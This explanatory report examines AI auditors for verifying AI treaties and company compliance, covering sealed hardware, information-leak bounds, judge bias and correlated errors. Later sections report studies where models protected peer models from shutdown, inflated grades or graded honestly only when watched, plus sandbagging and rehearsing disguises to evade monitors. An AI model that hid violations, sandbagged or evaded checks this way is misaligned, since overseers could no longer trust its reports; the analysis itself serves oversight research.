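The prover randomly swaps the three colours around and covers all the points. The verifier picks a line, and the prover uncovers the points at its two ends. The verifier sees two different colours, which reveals nothing about the rest because the prover swaps the colours again before every round. If the colouring is wrong, at least one line joins two points of the same colour. With 100 lines, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of picking such a line in each round, so a cheat has at most a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004% chance of passing 1,000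 rounds.

This works because the claim is exact. "The code has no hidden switch for the safety monitor" is much harder to state as mathematics, since programmers could write such a switch in many ways. Other cryptographic methods can run a language model on data that stays encrypted, but they are very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a speed of about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours.

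Two parties who don't trust each other can also use an intermediary they both trust. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this role to a language model. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, what it may read and which answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the code, has access to the database and answers only yes or no. It must not retain what it read.

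Shumailov and colleagues describe the guarantees as heuristic and weaker than a mathematical proof, because they depend on the model being competent and trustworthy. In a test on the colouring problem, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged only 35% of colourings correctly, though it more often wrote a correct program to check them. An inspectorate would therefore do better to use exact methods for exact claims, such as whether two files are identical, and to keep the AI auditor for questions that require judgement.

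### How the seal works

The auditor needs to run where neither side can watch or interfere with it. Most proposals use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The environment can also prove to an outsider which program it is running.

The proof relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The verifier sends the sealed computer a fresh random number. The hardware computes the hash of the program it has loaded and returns

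attestation = signature(hash of program, random number).

The chip signs the attestation with a secret key stored inside it, and the verifier checks the signature with a public key from the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation. If the program's source code is public, the verifier can compute the hash independently and check whether it matches.

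*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is any good. Both sides still have to read the auditor's source code before they agree to use it.

### Agentic Witnessing, step by step

The most complete design so far comes from Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*. He works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. His system has three parties: a verifier with questions, an inspected party with private files, and an AI auditor in a trusted execution environment. For the treaty on safety monitors, an inspection would go like this:

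1. The company signs a ticket that says how many questions the verifier may ask (for example, 40) and how many times the auditor may consult the files for each one (for example, 50).
2. The company starts the auditor in the sealed computer. Both sides check the attestation against the auditor's published code.
3. The company gives the auditor a signed list with the hash of every file. This commits the company to those files. If it changes one later, the hash won't match and the auditor will stop the inspection.
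4. The verifier asks a question, such as "Can any function turn off the monitor without writing to the log?" The auditor can list, search and read the files, and it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last.
5. The auditor answers true, false, unsure or error. A simple filter blocks everything else.
6. The verifier gets a signed certificate for each answer. The auditor's reasoning goes into a separate report that only the company can decrypt. The auditor keeps nothing after the session.

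Throughout the inspection, the company and the auditor both sign a running record of the auditor's requests and the company's replies. Each entry includes the hash of everything before it:

*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, request *i*, reply *i*).

The first hash, *H*₀, covers the list of files and the ticket. If someone later alters the third reply, *H*₃ and every hash after it will change, and the signatures will no longer match. The company therefore can't deny having shown the auditor a particular file.

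The verifier also uses an AI agent, which splits a broad question into narrow ones and chooses each one after seeing the previous answer. The company may want to know what such an agent could learn about its secrets from 40 one-word answers.

### At most 80 bits

If the verifier asks *K* questions and each has four possible answers, there are 4ᴷ possible sequences of answers. The verifier sees one of these sequences, so it can distinguish at most 4ᴷ possibilities for what the files contain. Measured in bits, the most it can learn from the answers is

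log₂(4ᴷ) = *K* × log₂(4) = 2*K*.

With 40 questions, the limit is 80 bits, or about ten characters of text. The limit holds even if the verifier tricks the auditor into helping it, because the filter is ordinary code that a cleverly worded question can't manipulate.

This protects large secrets well. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each contains about 1.1 trillion bits, so copying it at 80 bits per inspection would take about 14 billion inspections. It also protects a random 256-bit encryption key, since at least 176 bits would remain unknown after one inspection.

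A few yes-or-no answers can, however, reveal a small secret. One could confirm that a company has a secret military customer, or that a rumoured training method works. Ten can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. A rival that knew only that a model had between 100 billion and 100 trillion parameters could use ten answers to work out its size to within 1%. Finding a password of eight random lower-case letters would take 38 questions.

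The limit also covers only one session. Four sessions could in principle reveal the whole 256-bit key, and monthly inspections could reveal up to 960 bits a year. An agreement should therefore limit the total number of questions over its lifetime as well as the number in each session.

The auditor's response time can also reveal information. If the verifier could distinguish 16 response times, each question could leak another four bits, raising the limit for 40 questions from 80 bits to 240. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but he didn't build this into his prototype. At 20 minutes each, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

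Rowstron also suggests letting the inspected party approve each question in advance. This would stop a verifier from asking about passwords or customers. But the inspected party would learn what the verifier suspected, and could refuse the most important question. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate can count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

Longer answers would be more useful to the verifier but much harder to control. Duddu and He built a system that answers in ordinary sentences and tested it on real sealed hardware, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without protection, the models revealed secrets from a document in 59–100% of their answers to questions designed to extract them. The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer, which was rewritten if it gave anything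 away. This reduced the rate to between 1% and 3%. At 2% per answer, a verifier who asked 40 such questions would still have about a 55% chance of getting at least one secret.

### The test on 21 papers

Rowstron tested his prototype on public software that accompanied 21 computer science papers, treating the software as private. For each paper, the verifier's agent had to answer five broad questions by asking the auditor narrower ones. The auditor used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

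He then repeated the test as a negative control, with the verifier asking whether each piece of software matched a randomly chosen wrong paper. An auditor that tended to approve everything would have failed this test.

| Question about the software | With the right paper | With a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does it implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that it produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
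| Is it complete, and has somebody tested it? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 answers changed |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 answers changed |
| Does it implement its cryptography correctly? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 answers changed |

The first two rows are encouraging. The system rejected all 21 wrong papers on both questions. With the right papers, it gave five answers other than yes, which seemed correct to Rowstron when he looked into them. In one case, the software lacked most of the components the paper described.

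A wrong paper chosen at random is easy to reject, though, because it usually describes a completely different system. A company that wanted to cheat would submit code that was almost right. The auditor caught a smaller discrepancy in one case, when Rowstron had it compare a draft of his own paper with his code. It noticed that he hadn't yet programmed the limit on questions that the draft described.

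The last three rows are more worrying, because 18 of the 63 answers changed (29%) even though these questions don't depend on the paper and the software was the same both times. Five of the answers about cryptography switched between yes and no. Rowstron says the answers that changed seemed to be borderline cases, and recommends reading the verifier's full explanation instead of relying on one word. But the verifier's agent writes that explanation from the auditor's one-word answers, so it can't contain evidence that the auditor saw but didn't pass on.

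Rowstron gives no overall accuracy figure, because nobody checked every answer by hand. He compared the auditor's answers with those of Gemini CLI, a coding tool that had full access to the files. The two differed on 11 of the 105 answers. In one case, the auditor had called a piece of software complete, but Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty skeletons. The real number of errors could be higher than 11, since Gemini CLI used the same model as the auditor and may have made the same mistakes.

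The audits took between 20 and 85 minutes each, which is fast enough for most inspections, though seven of the 21 needed more than 40 questions. A stricter limit on questions would protect the company better but leave more of the verifier's questions unanswered.

### When another company runs the model

The privacy in this test was weaker than the design is meant to provide. Rowstron's computer had no trusted execution environment, so he simulated one. The language model also ran on its provider's servers, so every file the auditor read went to an outside company. The 80-bit limit applies only to what the verifier learns, so it doesn't stop the provider from seeing the files.

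Rowstron lets the inspected party choose the provider, so that party can use one it already has a confidentiality agreement with. That may be enough for a business checking a supplier, but a Chinese AI company would be very unlikely to send its training code to Google, or an American one to Alibaba.

The alternative is to run the model inside the sealed computer. Rowstron mentions small open-weight models such as Llama-8B, which protect the files better but are less capable. Larger models are becoming practical. In 2025, sealed environments couldn't span several AI chips, but according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the seal can now cover a group of chips and encrypt the connections between them. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which sealing slowed models by less than 7%.

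Using one of the best commercial models as the auditor would also require its developer to put the weights on a computer that may be in a rival's building. Shumailov and colleagues add that full attestation is impractical unless the model and the software around it are open, because otherwise the two sides can't check what they are trusting. For now, an auditor that both sides can examine will usually be weaker than the best model available.

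### Pilots with real companies

Companies have begun to use sealed computers for the simpler job of running a fixed test on a private model. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of what it calls double-blind evaluation. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

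OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier pilot, run with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI, that used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. The Google pilot used a real commercial model. But people chose the test in advance in both pilots, and neither shows how well an AI auditor would investigate a company's files.

*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* is closer to Rowstron's idea. It proposes running an open-source language model on a sealed computer so that an outside auditor can repeatedly check a company's internal practices. It also proposes using such a model to monitor customers' conversations, with proof that it checks only for agreed kinds of misuse.

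### Files that are missing or not in use

The company's signed list shows which files it gave the auditor, but can't show that these are all the files it has. In the treaty example, the company could leave out the file that contains the switch. The auditor might notice that other code refers to something missing, but a careful company would remove those references too.

Missing files can also make an innocent company look guilty. One of the five unexpected answers in Rowstron's test concerned Sarathi-Serve, a system for running language models. The verifier concluded that the software couldn't have produced the results in its paper, because two folders named in the paper were missing. The paper also mentioned a separate version of the software for reproducing its experiments, but the verifier never received that version.

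Even a complete set of files may differ from what the company runs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial solution for models. The system tests a model inside a sealed computer, called a trusted execution environment, and publishes the model's hash alongside its score. When the company later offers the model to customers from another sealed computer, that computer compares the hashes and runs the model only if they match. Each reply then comes with proof that it came from the tested model.

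This covers only the copies that run in sealed computers. The company could run a different model elsewhere, possibly in a data centre that inspectors haven't found. It would also need a new test after every update, because even a harmless change to the model produces a new hash.

### Who made the chip, and who can touch it

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer that signs it. Duddu and He assume that the manufacturer is honest, which is reasonable when two hospitals compare patient records. But the main suppliers of this technology, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American. If the United States and China inspected each other, China would have to trust that the American government hadn't made one of these companies sign a false attestation or leave a back door in its chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features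 built into chips.

Physical access to the computer is a risk even if the manufacturer is honest. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, called TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker places a small device between a computer's memory and its circuit board. Current chips encrypt the same data the same way each time it is stored at the same memory address, and both attacks exploit this repetition to extract secrets. A fix would require changes to the processor, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for one unrealistic.

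The location of the sealed computer therefore matters, because a company that houses it could extract the signing key and forge a clean result, and a verifier that houses it could extract the company's secrets. A cloud provider could host it, but rival states would have to agree on one that neither government could pressure. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides help to guard, along with devices that both have examined.

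Using chips from several manufacturers makes an inspection's result harder to forge but makes the company's files more likely to leak. Suppose the two sides run the same inspection on three kinds of chip, and each kind has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. A forger would have to fake all three results, and the chance that all three kinds are compromised is only 0.1%. But one compromised chip is enough to leak the files, and the chance of that rises from 10% to 27%. Schnabl and colleagues note the same trade-off.

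### A genuine signature on a wrong answer

If the hardware works as claimed and the files are complete and in use, the certificate proves that a particular auditor read these files and answered "false" when the verifier asked about a hidden switch. The auditor may still have overlooked the switch, misunderstood the question or been misled by a comment the company left in the code.

The verifier can't check the auditor's reasoning, because only the company can open the full report. This protects the company better than it protects the verifier. A company that is wrongly accused can open the report to show where the auditor went wrong, but one that is wrongly cleared has a strong reason to keep it closed.

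The two sides could agree in advance to have a neutral expert open a few randomly chosen reports, but that expert would then see some of the company's secrets. Since the auditor's code is public, the verifier could also measure the auditor's error rate beforehand by planting switches in its own software. But the company can run the same test to find a switch that the auditor misses.

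## Whether the auditor itself can be trusted

Suppose an auditor reads a company's code and reports that it contains no hidden switch, when there is one. The auditor may have overlooked the switch, which is an honest error. It may have judged the code leniently because a closely related model wrote it, which is bias. It may have found the switch and kept quiet, which is deception. Or the company may have written the code so that this auditor would miss it, which is manipulation.

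A wrong answer looks the same to the verifier whatever caused it, but a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. For example, asking again may correct a careless mistake, but an auditor that lied the first time would presumably lie again.

### Honest errors

A language model's verdict can depend on things unrelated to the evidence. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families of related models judge which of two answers was better, and showed them each pair in both orders. The judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order changed, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. They tended to pick whichever answer came first. These were fairly old open-weight models, so newer auditors may be more consistent.

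The background material given to an auditor can also affect its findings. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes giving Petri's auditor model some outside code, and transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour. In some cases the auditor drew out less of the target's behaviour when it had the code, and the transcripts did not convincingly help. Two inspectorates could therefore use the same auditor on the same model and report different results if they gave it different background material.

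An AI auditor can make false accusations when the test is defective. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI auditors looked for cases where a model reached the right answer to a science problem by an illegitimate shortcut. Human experts checked a sample and found that about 3% of the problems were defective. Two of these led to false accusations because a model's attempts to solve an impossible problem looked like cheating. The experts also checked whether the model had carried out the important steps, while the auditors mostly judged whether the text looked like a proper derivation.

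Precise instructions can make AI monitors much more accurate. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that nine AI monitors did little better than chance at a task that a 20-line program performs optimally. When told what to compare, the models scored 99.7% and 100% in two tests. But a verifier who knows exactly what to compare can often write a program instead. AI auditors are most needed where nobody can specify the check in advance.

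### Favouring related models

Favouritism is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues controlled for this by comparing how much different judges supported the same answers, for instance whether a Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers more than judges from other families did. Judges from all four families favoured answers from their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, even though no model judged its own answers.

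The average was 6.7 points. That could change the result for a model close to a pass mark, but it wouldn't be enough to pass a model far below it. In the top ten of one well-known leaderboard, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than this.

Judges may favour related models partly because their answers are familiar. Each token of a related model's answer was about twice as predictable to the judge as a token from another family. When Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the favouritism shrank by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the favouritism. Familiarity would also explain why hiding the models' names has so little effect. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding names removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own work.

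Favouritism also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly at all in some weaker Claude models, and reversed in one small Llama model. A model flagging its own work less often than others' doesn't by itself show favouritism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models', but the two other auditors flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so it may have taken fewer shortcuts.

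A different bias appears when a model checks something it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, showed ten models the same actions either in a new conversation or as the model's own previous step. The models tended to rate the actions as safer when they appeared as the model's own step. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code it had just written. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, so the effect seems to come from where the code appears in the conversation.

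An outside inspector would normally start a new conversation, which avoids this bias. The bias matters more for a verifier that relies on a developer's own monitoring, because some developers let an agent review its own work.

The obvious remedy for favouritism is an auditor from a different developer, though models from rival developers may still make the same mistakes. In 2025, for example, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and found two of them, o3 and o4-mini, at least as well aligned as its own. Anthropic had a commercial reason to find the opposite, so the result is mildly reassuring. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a company's model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

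### Why a second auditor helps less than it seems

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

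The effect on a pair of auditors is easy to calculate. Let *m* be the share of violations that each auditor misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

The *m*² term is the share of violations that two independent auditors would both miss, and the rest is the extra overlap due to correlated misses. If each auditor misses 20% of violations, independent auditors would both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, so the second auditor would catch 40% of the violations the first one misses.

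Researchers have measured such correlations for AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The table applies the correlations from both papers to two auditors that each miss 20%.

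| Pair of auditors | Correlation | Measured by | Violations both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | – | 4% |
| A leading model and a small open-weight one | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues | 5% |
| Two small open-weight models | 0.21 | Hossain and colleagues | 7% |
| Two from a panel of nine models | 0.39 | Kohli | 10% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues | 13% |
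| Identical | 1 | – | 20% |

The leading models were the most accurate judges, at 91–93%, but they also shared the most errors, even though they came from three different companies. Auditing is a different task from judging, so auditors' errors could be more or less correlated than these judges' errors were.

Adding more auditors brings quickly diminishing returns. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

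*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. By this formula, Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. An inspectorate would therefore do better to have a person look at every case flagged by at least one auditor. This would produce more false alarms. If two auditors each wrongly flag 5% of innocent cases, again with a correlation of 0.5, people would have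 to check 7.4% of those cases.

People seem to share fewer errors with each other than models do. On Kohli's measure, human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This is a reason to have a person check some of what the AI auditors pass, even if the person is no more accurate than they are.

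### Planted cases as a running check

To estimate how often an auditor misses violations, the verifier can plant some itself and check how many the auditor finds. If the auditor misses each planted violation with probability *m*, the chance that it finds all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. An auditor with a 5% miss rate would find all 59 out of 59 only 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8% of the time. So if the auditor finds all 59, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%.

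| Planted cases, all found | Miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | below 10% |
| 59 | below 5% |
| 299 | below 1% |
| 2,995 | below 0.1% |

If the auditor misses one of 59 planted cases, its true miss rate could be almost 8%. The verifier would need 93 planted cases with only one miss to bring the possible miss rate back below 5%.

The same table works for false alarms, with innocent cases in place of violations. An auditor that clears all 59 innocent cases in a test may still wrongly flag up to 5% of innocent cases, which would be far too many for an inspectorate that checks a million transcripts.

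The verifier has to keep planting cases because the auditor can change. The developer may update the model, or the auditor may pass a request to an older model. At five cases a week, the verifier would have a fresh set of 59 every 12 weeks. This schedule would be slow to reveal a sudden fault, but it would take few resources.

Planted cases can also test the system that sends activity to the auditor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers often use cheap monitors for most activity and save the strongest ones for work that looks risky. Some activity may escape monitoring or go to a weak monitor by mistake. The paper suggests that outside evaluators check the monitoring coverage and accuracy that developers report. If the evaluators send a planted violation through the ordinary system, they also learn whether it reached the right monitor.

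In a sealed inspection, the verifier can't add anything to the company's files, but it could run decoy inspections of its own software before and after the real one. Ideally, the auditor could not tell which inspection was real.

The main weakness is that 59 successes support a claim only about violations that resemble the planted ones, so a verifier that plants 59 crude switches learns very little about a subtle one. In AuditBench, the same behaviours were more than twice as hard to find when researchers had planted them differently. Khullar and colleagues similarly found that a monitor could look reliable on stored examples of code that somebody else had written, but be much worse at judging code it had just written itself.

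### An auditor that keeps quiet

An auditor may be good at finding violations and still hide them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models by having them assess another model, or manage its files, at a fictional company. Doing the job properly would lead the company to shut the other model down. All eight sometimes acted to protect the other model, although nobody had asked them to.

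Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that some AI models inflated the scores of another model they were grading. Some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, which would at least alert an inspectorate.

These results may not carry over to real audits. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind studied earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid being shut down, and found that the behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions stopped stressing how important the model's goal was. Dawn Song, who led the newer research, says her instructions contained no such language. But the situations were still invented, and her team doesn't know why the models behaved as they did. The results are worrying because the situations resemble an audit, where a bad finding could also lead to a model's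 shutdown.

The verifier could avoid telling the auditor what will happen to the target model. An auditor that reads code and answers one narrow question has less reason to protect anybody. But a capable auditor might guess the consequences from the question.

Planted cases help show whether an auditor can be trusted only if the auditor can't recognise them. Suppose a dishonest auditor reports every violation it identifies as planted and hides the rest. If it recognises 95% of planted cases, it has a 5% chance of reporting all 59 planted cases in a test, but the chance rises to 55% if it recognises 99%.

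Human review can also fail if the auditor is dishonest. In Anthropic's blind test, reading the highest-scored transcripts worked because the auditing agent had scored them honestly. A dishonest agent could give the worst transcripts low scores, so people would also have to read a random sample.

A verifier also can't simply choose a model that has passed an honesty test. Researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark showing whether a model is trustworthy enough to do safety research on its own, and that people haven't agreed on what would count as trustworthy enough.

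### Manipulation by the inspected party

The inspected party prepares much of what the auditor sees, and it can also train the target model to mislead the auditor. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team couldn't reliably tell which of five models another team had made to sandbag. Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging ones imitated weaker models too well. The AI Security Institute found examining the models' internal activity significantly more promising. A verifier should therefore ask for access to that activity, although a company that trains a model to deceive could also try to disguise what happens inside it.

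A company might also persuade the auditor. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* asks whether an AI system can make another AI's audit of it less independent just by explaining its point of view. The Hugging Face inquiry suggests this could happen, since the AI analysts tended to accept the attackers' reasons even though the attackers hadn't written them for the analysts. A company could write its documents and code comments with the auditor in mind.

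The verifier could give a second auditor only the actions and the working code, without any explanations. If the two auditors disagreed, a person could examine the explanation that caused the disagreement. But the second auditor would raise more false alarms, because some conduct looks bad without an explanation. It would also miss the admissions that agents sometimes make in their written reasoning.

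### The rehearsal problem

A state will insist on examining an auditor before letting it read secrets or accepting its verdict. Two rival states would therefore both want a copy, but a state with a copy can practise evading the auditor in private.

Suppose the auditor catches 95% of the ways a state might disguise a violation. A state that privately tests one disguise after another will need about 20 attempts, on average, to find one that passes. It will then use only that disguise in the real inspection, so the auditor may have almost no chance of catching the violation, even though its detection rate was 95% in every honest test.

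Keeping the auditor secret would prevent the inspected state from practicing how to evade it, but then that state couldn't tell whether its rival had built the auditor to steal secrets or invent violations.

One reply is to share the auditor with the inspected state but withhold the questions until the state has committed to its files. Suppose the best disguise survives 90% of the possible questions. Twenty questions would then expose it 88% of the time, if each had an independent chance of doing so. However, a cheating state can guess many of the questions from the treaty's text and rehearse answers to thousands of variations. The verifier would also have to refuse any demand that the state approve the questions in advance.

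Using several auditors makes it harder to rehearse a disguise, but shared errors weaken this remedy too. If a disguise has a 5% chance of passing each auditor, a cheat needs on average about 20 attempts to get past one auditor and about 400 to get past two whose errors are independent. If the two auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the cheat needs only about 38 attempts, because a disguise that fools one auditor is likely to fool the other.

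The verifier could also add a private auditor that the inspected state has never seen. In a sealed inspection with one-word answers, the state would have to trust the seal and the filter, but not the auditor, and it couldn't practice deceiving the auditor beforehand. A hostile auditor could still use its limited answers to leak the most valuable facts, look for flaws in the seal, or report a violation that doesn't exist. To guard against false accusations, an agreement could treat the private auditor's finding only as a reason for a closer look by the shared auditor or by people.

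Random human checks are useful because a cheat can't repeatedly test a disguise on the actual inspectors in private. Inspectors with only a 30% chance of noticing a disguised violation each year would have an 83% chance of noticing one that stayed in place for five years. But the inspectors would see some of the secrets that the AI auditor was supposed to protect, so the states would have to agree on how many files inspectors may open.

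None of these replies restores the original 95%, but together they make cheating less certain to succeed, which may be enough to deter it if getting caught would have serious consequences.

### Weaker auditors for stronger models

Deception and rehearsal are both reasons to consider an auditor less capable than the target model. People can study a small, older model for longer, both sides can run it on their own computers, and it is probably less able to deceive. But it may also miss more deception.

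*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) tested oversight in four games between an overseer and a stronger model, and measured the gap between them in Elo points. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points higher is expected to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds at that gap when each trusted model may help oversee the next stronger one.

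| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the overseen models get stronger. Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to a software inspection, so its 10% chance is discouraging. These estimates come from simplified games with older models, and a real inspector would have more time and better tools. But *The Oversight Game* (2025), summarising other research, also concludes that weaker models can judge stronger ones in some conditions and fail when the stronger model is too far ahead.

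The gap matters most when the auditor has to know the right answer. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. They found that the graders underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had themselves gotten wrong. The graders also overrated weaker models that shared their mistakes. An auditor judging a stronger model's research might therefore report errors that aren't there.

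An auditor's capability may matter less for narrower checks. In *The Oversight Gap*, the stronger monitors were not noticeably better than the weaker ones, although a test of nine models could only have detected a large difference. All the monitors did well once it was clear what to compare. A weak auditor could probably check whether a person had approved each training run, however capable the target model was.

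A weak auditor can also be useful beside a strong one because it makes different mistakes. For auditors with different miss rates, the share of violations that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Suppose a strong auditor misses 10% of violations. Adding a second auditor that is equally strong, with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, leaves 6.0% that both miss. Adding a weak auditor that misses 35%, with the correlation of 0.07 that they measured, leaves 4.5%. The weak auditor is therefore the better addition, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

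People still have to establish the right answers when the auditor is weaker than the model it audits, though. Kohli cites a 2025 proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's bias can reduce the amount of ground truth required by at most half. If people would need to check 1,000 answers to evaluate a model without an AI judge, they would still need to check at least 500 with such a judge.

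The two kinds of auditor could also divide the work, with the strong one searching for violations and pointing to the exact file or line, and the weak one checking each claim. This would catch invented violations, but not real ones that the strong auditor left out, because the weak auditor would have no claim to check. The verifier could have a second strong model argue that the first had missed something, and let the weak auditor decide between them. That would resemble the debate game, where oversight still failed about half the time.

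## Who runs the auditor and who acts on its findings

An AI auditor's finding can be correct and still have no effect if nobody acts on it. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every large training run, and an AI auditor reading a company's job logs finds a run that nobody approved. Someone then has to receive the finding, see enough of the logs to believe it, hear the company's explanation and have the authority to stop the run.

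If staff need two days to check an alarm, the company has ten days to reply and the regulator takes three more to issue an order, a run that triggers an alarm on its first day stops on day 16. A run on 1,000 chips would be stopped in time, since it would need 29 days to reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the order would come much too late for a run on 10,000 chips, which would reach the limit in three days.

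A company that hires an auditor voluntarily can control the whole process. It chooses the auditor, holds the logs, comments on the draft report and decides whether to stop the run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes rules that would weaken this control. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it. The company could correct factual errors in the report before publication, its objections would be recorded, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining dispute. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary.

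Under these rules the auditor still couldn't stop the run. That power has to come from a law or a treaty.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level and rough cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: $300,000–600,000 | Weeks or a few months of testing through the model's ordinary interface, with some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed models, and anything the company hides on purpose |
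| AAL-2, moderate: $1 million or more | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, computing records and interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and the company followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high: several million dollars a year | Years, with full access to all models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
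| AAL-4, very high: several million dollars a year | Permanent, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought that, with large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend AAL-1 for advanced developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

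The levels matter because an auditor's correct findings about one model may not hold for the whole company. A company's best-known product may be well protected while an internal model with wider permissions is not. Engineers may also loosen a filter the day after the test. An AAL-1 report mostly covers one system for a short time, so a regulator would be wrong to read it as a verdict on the company.

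An agreement between the United States and China might need AAL-4. At that level, auditors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn a reward for revealing hidden computing power. Proposals to have AI auditors verify a treaty therefore depend on the level that is furthest from being achieved.

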